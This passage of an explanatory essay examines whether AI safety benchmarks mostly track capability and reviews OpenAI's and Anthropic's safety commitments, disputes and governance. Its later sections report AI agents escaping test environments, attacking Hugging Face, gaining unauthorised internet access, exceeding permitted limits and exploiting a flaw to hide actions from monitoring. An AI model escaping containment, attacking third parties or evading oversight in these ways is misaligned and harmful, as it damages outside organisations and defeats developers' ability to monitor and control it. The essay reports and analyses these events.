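For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

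| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by users | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text games) | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
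| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Oversight of stronger AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Resistance to attack | ANLI (misleading questions) | 0.82 |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| | Jailbreaks found by computer search (GCG) | −0.28 |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.88 |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −0.81 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −0.86 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, and the name of a research area was a poor guide to which ones. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in a story, but they were also more likely to flatter the user. They handled confusing wording better but were no better at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past their training. Similarly, among image models, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with general accuracy,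 while resistance to deliberate attacks had a correlation of −0.42.

The weapons tests have negative figures because of how they are scored. A model gets a lower safety score if it knows more about dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking, and capable models know more about most things. Ren and colleagues considered these tests unsuitable for safetywashing because nobody can raise the score just by building a stronger model. However, a weak model scores well even if nobody has tried to make it safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 may deserve the worse safety rating because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

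The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds a penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. The more accurate model therefore looks better calibrated when it isn't. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure without the penalty had a correlation of 0.20.

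Ren and colleagues gave three explanations for why capabilities work passes as safety work. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. The third is that people assume a paper is about safety if a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, so the work is "godfathered" in, although the same paper by other people would look like ordinary capabilities work. This is a direct case of borrowed credibility. All three explanations are plausible, but the correlations do not test them. One test would be to show reviewers the same papers with and without the names.

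The paper criticises one company, Google DeepMind, by name. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes a set of questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake and do not accuse the company of deception. They include no reply from Google.

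They had interests of their own. Hendrycks helped create several of the benchmarks and has long promoted his own account of which safety research is worth doing. The paper calls a rival approach, the more philosophical tradition of alignment theory, "counterproductive" for guiding machine learning research. But it also reports that ETHICS, one of Hendrycks's own benchmarks, mostly measures capability, as does the set of confusing photographs he helped collect.

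### What a high correlation shows

If a safety score rises with capability, a developer can usually raise it by training a larger model for longer. The developer may then announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), written for people who set AI standards, lists this as a source of risk from general-purpose AI.

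The property may still be well worth having. People are better off with AI systems that give true answers, even if the systems do so because they are more capable. Ren and colleagues concluded that if truthfulness will improve anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on something that will not. A high correlation with capability also doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. The BBQ paper was open about the purpose of its easy questions, and a benchmark might measure something distinct when it is new but track capability a few years later.

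A low correlation with capability proves even less, and Ren and colleagues cautioned that it is no sign of quality. A benchmark that marked answers by tossing a coin would measure nothing, yet its correlation with capability would be about zero.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues 2024), their summary for LessWrong, drew several criticisms. The user shash42 pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, and that their developers may have done more to make them safe. Capability and safety scores could then rise together even if one did not cause the other. A developer that trained its strongest models to forget dangerous biology could also reverse the result for weapons knowledge. Someone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models that had received unusual amounts of safety training.

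The co-author adamk accepted that the correlations do not prove a causal link, and did not claim that they would hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. The results for base models weaken the objection about newer models, because base models have not yet had the training developers usually use to make a model helpful and teach it to refuse bad requests. Among base models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA and −0.66 with sycophancy, so better safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation for at least those two benchmarks.

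Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that a correlation doesn't show how much the scores differ. If five models scored 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 in order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, but no company would advertise a gain of a tenth of a point. adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters too. The best candidates for safetywashing are benchmarks whose scores follow capability closely and rise a lot with it.

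The number and range of models also matter. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.8 among 26 models could reflect a true value from 0.6 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.4 could reflect one from 0 to 0.7. The highest figures in the table are therefore fairly reliable, but some near the cut-off could belong on the other side of it. The models also ranged from tiny ones to some of the strongest openly available in early 2024. Differences in capability over such a wide range will largely determine many scores, but they might explain much less of the difference between two leading models.

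adamk and colleagues limited their argument to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and excluded those meant only to detect whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability. They also expected some of the figures to change. Truthfulness had been less closely tied to capability in weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might go the same way, so that stronger models would eventually flatter people less.

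### Newer models and newer tests

The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight that ranked models unreliably or left too little room to distinguish the best models. They then tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike, and whether those that claim to measure different things rank them differently. They did not calculate a single capabilities score.

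Several areas of safety failed this test. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own area. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative, as Ren and colleagues had found for weapons knowledge and sycophancy.

Desai and colleagues also tested, for each pair of benchmarks, whether they could predict a model's individual answers better by assuming two separate underlying abilities instead of one. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, assuming two abilities improved the predictions by only 0.012 when one benchmark was about ethics and the other about capability. The improvement was the same for two capability benchmarks, so the ethics tests seem to require little that the capability tests don't.

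BBQ, a bias benchmark, was again a problem because it also tests reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was about 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

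Tests of refusal did better. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so tests of excessive caution rank models in nearly the opposite order from tests of refusal. Assuming two separate abilities improved the predictions for this pairing by 0.062, more than for any other. A developer therefore cannot improve both scores just by making the model refuse more.

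The study also found that benchmarks scored the same way often ranked models alike, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure, especially if another AI model marked the answers. Some of what looks like shared capability, or shared safety, may therefore come from the format of the test. Ren and colleagues did not test for this effect.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. It measured capability by two tests of academic knowledge. In one of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, above five of the 21 models with usable results, although it could not tell unsafe records from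 harmless ones. Scores on one of the knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.76 with that measure, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised. A company could therefore claim that results on R-Judge closely follow capability, or that they barely do, by choosing which figure to report.

More capable models completed more ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they did not consistently behave better. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones did worse in fictional scenarios that tempted an agent to blackmail someone or leak secrets (a correlation of −0.44). When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether the relationship had really changed. Models with similar knowledge scores could also differ a lot in safety depending on the developer. This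 suggests that developers' choices matter, although the study could not show which ones.

Small samples were a recurring problem. When Wang and colleagues compared seven models, agents that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Anyone who reports a benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, should therefore also say which models they used.

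Targeted safety training can still make a measurable difference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that such training reduced agents' vulnerabilities substantially more than would be expected from general improvements in capability. This suggests that safety requires more than better models.

The main finding from 2024 therefore still holds in a weaker form. Some well-known safety scores mostly measure capability, and Desai and colleagues reached similar results for models released before and after October 2024. The individual correlations are much less dependable, because they change with the models, the scoring and the type of task. Neither study reports separate results for the strongest models of autumn 2026, which are much more capable than any Ren and colleagues tested, so applying even the main finding to them is an extrapolation.

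## OpenAI: safety as a founding promise

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made promises about its own conduct since 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Such promises can take years to check, whereas a benchmark lets outsiders check a claim about a model fairly quickly. The AI safety community gave OpenAI ideas, staff and money. Critics now say that the company dropped several of its promises once they became expensive, and OpenAI disputes much of this.

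### Ideas, recruits and the founding

OpenAI's founders had read earlier writers who worried about AI. Early in 2015 Altman recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how advanced AI could escape human control. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The tweet is weak evidence by itself, because Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had long warned against the kind of work OpenAI does.

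Emails that OpenAI published in 2024, in response to a lawsuit by Musk, are better evidence. A week after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published an essay objecting to its plan to share its research. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps whoever is least careful. The essay reached Musk. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. Sutskever added that until then, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

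This is awkward for OpenAI, because researchers who joined for its openness did not know that its leaders also saw openness as a way to recruit them. But the private plan was more cautious than the public one by the AI safety community's standards, so it is poor evidence that the concern about safety was insincere.

The community also supplied staff. By 2017 OpenAI's researchers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

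People disagree about whether any of this was necessary. In early 2023 Oliver Habryka's team, Lightcone, closed the offices it ran for the community in Berkeley, partly because he had come to doubt that the community was doing good. He argued that the community had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One reader accepted this for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, but was less sure about OpenAI. The reader had heard that key people met at EA conferences, but pointed out that this is a much weaker claim than saying OpenAI would not exist without EA. Another reader asked what events seven years earlier had to do with closing an office now. Lightcone replied that the offices had led people to take jobs at these companies, and that the companies were now central to a dangerous race.

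The first reader's doubt seems sound, because Musk had money and Google's purchase of DeepMind had already alarmed him. The community's ideas probably mattered to the founders, but they could get those ideas from books.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

The community's most visible contribution came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal and wrote that the case for it depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy.

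Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any industry organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups that worked only on AI risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

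OpenAI and Open Philanthropy each gained credibility from the other. Open Philanthropy hoped the partnership would make safety work look more legitimate and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. Most academics still thought such work was fringe, so a leading laboratory's interest was very valuable to the field.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, recorded a past disagreement with OpenAI, which had at first stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought it might prove safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, but OpenAI's leaders later returned to the idea of wide distribution. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed".

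The conflicts of interest were unusually close. Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this, and that OpenAI staff had reviewed the announcement, so readers knew to be careful, but they still lacked an independent opinion. Open Philanthropy's judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the right organisations rested largely on the views of its technical advisers. At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had excluded their views.

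Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI had richer backers and so gained acceptance as a safety venture, more than money, from Open Philanthropy's grant. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Anyone who used grant size to judge which groups took safety seriously would therefore have ranked OpenAI first, although most of its work at the time was ordinary AI research.

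Hoffman was probably right about the effect on OpenAI's standing, but he was guessing at the motive. Someone who later reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky remembered that Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy's involvement but was relaxed about whether it joined. This person thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and that it would have raised its next round of money earlier instead.

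A critic replied that frontier research is a matter of luck, like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. For a laboratory with no other money, $30 million buys a 26% chance. For one that already has $100 million, it adds about 10 percentage points, and for one with $1 billion, almost nothing. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received roughly $130 million in donations altogether, so the middle case is the closest. The funder's side answered that OpenAI could have raised another $30 million elsewhere. Even so, the grant was nearly as large as Musk's whole contribution, so it is hard to dismiss as a token.

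Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved on the board, which he left in 2021. Someone recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented the employee from describing them. That may be true, but outsiders can't give it much weight.

### The charter, the computing power and the board

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values and cared about safety if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

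OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause, and it is hard to say whether it has broken it, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to building AGI. A promise like this can earn trust for years even though nobody can enforce it.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing power. The non-profit's board stayed in control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

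The promise about computing power looked much easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. One observer noticed at once how quickly that share would shrink as OpenAI acquired more computing power. The amount used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total supply had grown that fast, the pledge would have been about 5% of it after one year, 1% after two and 0.06% after four. A company's total supply probably grows more slowly than that, but the pledge still sounded larger than it was, because the amount was fixed while the supply grew.

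Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The pledge had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could in theory still have caught up, but it dissolved the team that same month, less than a year after announcing it.

By then the charter's main safeguard had also failed. On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. The directors gave almost no details. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned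 within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and had misinformed it several times about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that a law firm's review had found that Altman's removal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both can be right, because a board may dismiss a chief executive whose word it no longer trusts even if it has no concern about a particular product. The review also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

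The board had full legal power to fire Altman. But it had explained its decision to nobody, and the people whose support it needed had good financial reasons to prefer him. Anyone reassured since 2019 by the non-profit's control over the company had been relying on a power that failed within a week of the board using it.

### Departures and silence

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

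A few days later Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI's future risks, had refused to sign, even though he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

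Of everything OpenAI did before 2026, the exit agreements are the hardest to reconcile with its stated values. Budgets could explain why it fell short on computing power, but the agreements kept its best-informed critics quiet and so made the company look better than those critics thought it was. Because of the agreements, outsiders in 2022 could have learned very little from how few former employees complained about OpenAI's safety work.

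### A new corporate form

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a larger change, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removing the old limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake, which makes up most of the foundation's valuation of roughly $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the plan after obtaining conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety.

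The foundation appoints the company's directors, so it still has formal control. But Inside Philanthropy (2026) points out that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are responsible for holding themselves to the mission. The foundation had made a round of grants worth $40.5 million, about 0.03% of its paper wealth. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the amount "embarrassingly small", although OpenAI's foundation can't easily spend shares it has not sold.

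### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk's lawsuit seemed likely to settle whether OpenAI had broken a founding promise. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

A jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. The jurors found only that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as her own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form required jurors to decide first whether the time limit had passed and to stop there if it had, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed a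 charitable trust. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, warns against reading the result as a court's approval of OpenAI's business model.

The jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates set by the time limits on his claims. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives those dates as between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so on this finding, the commercial race that followed it came too late to explain the harm Musk alleged.

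Neither side is neutral. Musk tried to take control of OpenAI in 2018, and he now owns a competitor, xAI. He insists that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only open question is when they did it. OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival. Musk has promised to appeal, but he had not yet filed when Mondaq published its account, because he was waiting for a ruling that would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. The remaining claims are mostly about competition law. The judge has doubted whether they can succeed and has appointed a mediator.

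### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models on hacking tasks when the models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaving agents.

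California sued on 16 November. Its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards from its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

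Of the charges against OpenAI, this one comes closest to accusing it of safetywashing, because the state compares a specific public assurance with what the company was doing at the time. If the allegation about oversight is right, the assurance was false, but it would still be unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew that, because a company can miss the signs of an escape while sincerely believing that it is watching closely.

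Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been minor, and being on the list does not make any of them a confirmed cyberattack. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the lawsuit, but in October it said that it had strengthened its safeguards, told the affected organisations and published its findings.

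One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, whose job is to keep the company to its mission. Bonta's office had approved that arrangement only 13 months earlier.

### Pauses, a shelved model and the evaluators

OpenAI's next actions are the best evidence in its favour. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised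 activity by its agents.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. Holding back a flagship model is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a charter, and a company that cared only about appearances would more likely have released the model with a reassuring document.

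OpenAI may also have paused out of self-interest. By September regulators and legislators were already asking about Hugging Face, and a second serious attack could have harmed OpenAI more than a delay. The pauses were also short, about two weeks in August and less in September, but that would be expected if the repairs were quick. Most of the outside evidence on the repairs is incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

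OpenAI's record on openness is worse. It published a policy on 16 September that favours disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies, including OpenAI, have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Both accounts could describe the same acts, since giving information to an outside researcher can be seen as either safety work or a leak.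 Outsiders can't judge which account is fairer without the internal files.

On 12 September Altman made a new pledge that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

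The terms support that conclusion. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

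This is a smaller version of what happened with the computing power. Altman publicly made a simple, generous promise, and the company delivered something real but narrower. In 2026, however, outsiders could read the terms within days.

### Three readings of the record

Some members of the community believe that OpenAI used them. In its early years, it needed idealistic researchers who could have earned more at Google, and someone respected to vouch for it. It needed both much less after Microsoft's first investment. Since then, the people and arrangements that could have restrained it have mostly gone, including the directors with EA ties and the superalignment team. OpenAI's mistakes have also nearly all favoured the company, as one would expect if it were acting in its own interests.

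This reading fits the exit agreements well but fits the founding years poorly, since Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership and OpenAI accepted a director whose declared purpose was to push for safety. Lists of broken promises are also a biased sample, because few people record the promises a company keeps.

A more charitable explanation is that everyone meant what they said and competition changed the company. The founders thought it would be safer if a careful group reached advanced AI first. Staying ahead took billions of dollars from investors, and talented staff wanted shares. By November 2023, so many people had so much at stake that the board could not act against them. This is the best explanation for the missing computing power and the new corporate form. It works less well for the agreements that silenced former staff, which did nothing to help OpenAI build better models. OpenAI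 had also foreseen the problem of competition, since its 2018 charter included a promise about it but left the company to decide when that promise applied.

On the most hopeful reading, the community's involvement gave it influence that made OpenAI safer than it would otherwise have been. Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues did early work there on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, which later became a standard way to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People from the same community keep finding weaknesses that OpenAI then fixes. Without these ties, OpenAI might never have created the superalignment team it later dissolved, and might not have held back a finished model.

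But the same training method also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell, and so helped start the race. Open Philanthropy had mainly wanted the board seat, but influence over research seems to have lasted much longer than influence over who runs the company.

If OpenAI would have existed without the community, the community bears little blame for its founding, and sending careful people there made more sense. But that doesn't strengthen the case for publicly vouching for OpenAI. Researchers could have joined, and Karnofsky could have argued for safety as a board member, without a funder telling the public that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with it.

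## Anthropic: a disputed case

In 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company has closer ties to the AI safety community than OpenAI had, and has asked people to trust it because it is careful. Most of its critics argue that people supported it because of assurances it later dropped, though they do not accuse it of anything like FTX's fraud. Its defenders answer that the assurances were weaker than people remember, and that Anthropic has sometimes been cautious even when this significantly hurt the company.

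### Founders, investors and a marriage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI. His sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, is Anthropic's president. The community also supplied much of the early money. Jaan Tallinn, who had backed Alameda, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part. Bankman-Fried led the $580 million second round in April 2022. Anthropic named these investors in its announcements.

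The closest tie is through Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 had married Daniela Amodei and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That year, while still at Open Philanthropy, he worked with METR to develop the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", in which a company states which safeguards it needs before it builds or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic was the first to publish one.

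Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy a year later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) takes "significant responsibility" for the change. He was open about his marriage, but someone who saw a major funder and a major AI company favouring the same kind of policy in 2023 could easily have counted them as two independent opinions.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

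Anthropic's leaders expect other companies to build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and think the outcome will be better if a careful company is at the frontier. When it announced its first policy in September 2023, Anthropic called work with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce the risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, also argues in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that if Anthropic stopped training such models while others continued, it would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all".

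The company also hopes that rivals will copy its safeguards, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 other companies that now have such a policy. These policies also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, because it got many busy departments at the company to work on the same goal. He isn't sure that this goal deserved so much effort.

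Oliver Habryka was more critical of the plan in a January 2023 message to users of the Berkeley offices he was closing. The published version, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, summarises the plan as "we are the good guys", followed by a lot of capabilities work to gain a seat at the table. He thought this might succeed, but only if Anthropic's leaders deserved trust, and he had only "marginally better ability" to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race.

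Two months after FTX failed, Habryka was admitting how little he could tell about anyone's character from outside. He wasn't claiming that Anthropic's leaders were like FTX's. The second part of his objection would apply even if Anthropic's leaders were entirely honest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careless company leads and 5% if a careful one does. If Anthropic is careful and has a one-in-four chance of leading when it matters, its existence lowers the risk from 15% to 12.5%. But another strong competitor may leave every company less time for safety work. If that raises the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points no matter who leads, the world would be safer without Anthropic. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who agree about the company's character can still disagree about whether it should exist.

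### What supporters heard about the frontier

Many people in the community remember Anthropic, or people who worked there, saying that the company would not push the frontier, meaning that it would not build AI systems more capable than the best existing ones. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had the same impression. He says that people made career decisions because of it, and that Anthropic should have known this and corrected them if they were wrong.

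Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, gives the most specific recollection. He says that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him the company "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about their working there. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has since agreed that such talk helped the company recruit people who cared about safety, more than the scaling policy did. Thomas had little to gain from saying so, so his statement is better evidence than a critic's memory.

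Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, gives some support to both sides. The company wrote that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress and had used the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022 instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is consistent with what Bloom heard, but Anthropic was describing its practice at the time and did not promise to continue it.

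Many employees disputed Habryka's view that the company had broken a promise, and he concedes that most of the evidence is private. The phrase is also vague, since it could mean holding back research that would help competitors, declining to release the best model, or declining to train it. An employee who meant the first might have left a listener expecting the third. Robert Long, who studies the possible welfare of AI systems, suggested that Anthropic's official position never strictly implied the promise, but that the company gave a strong impression of having made it and benefited from that impression.

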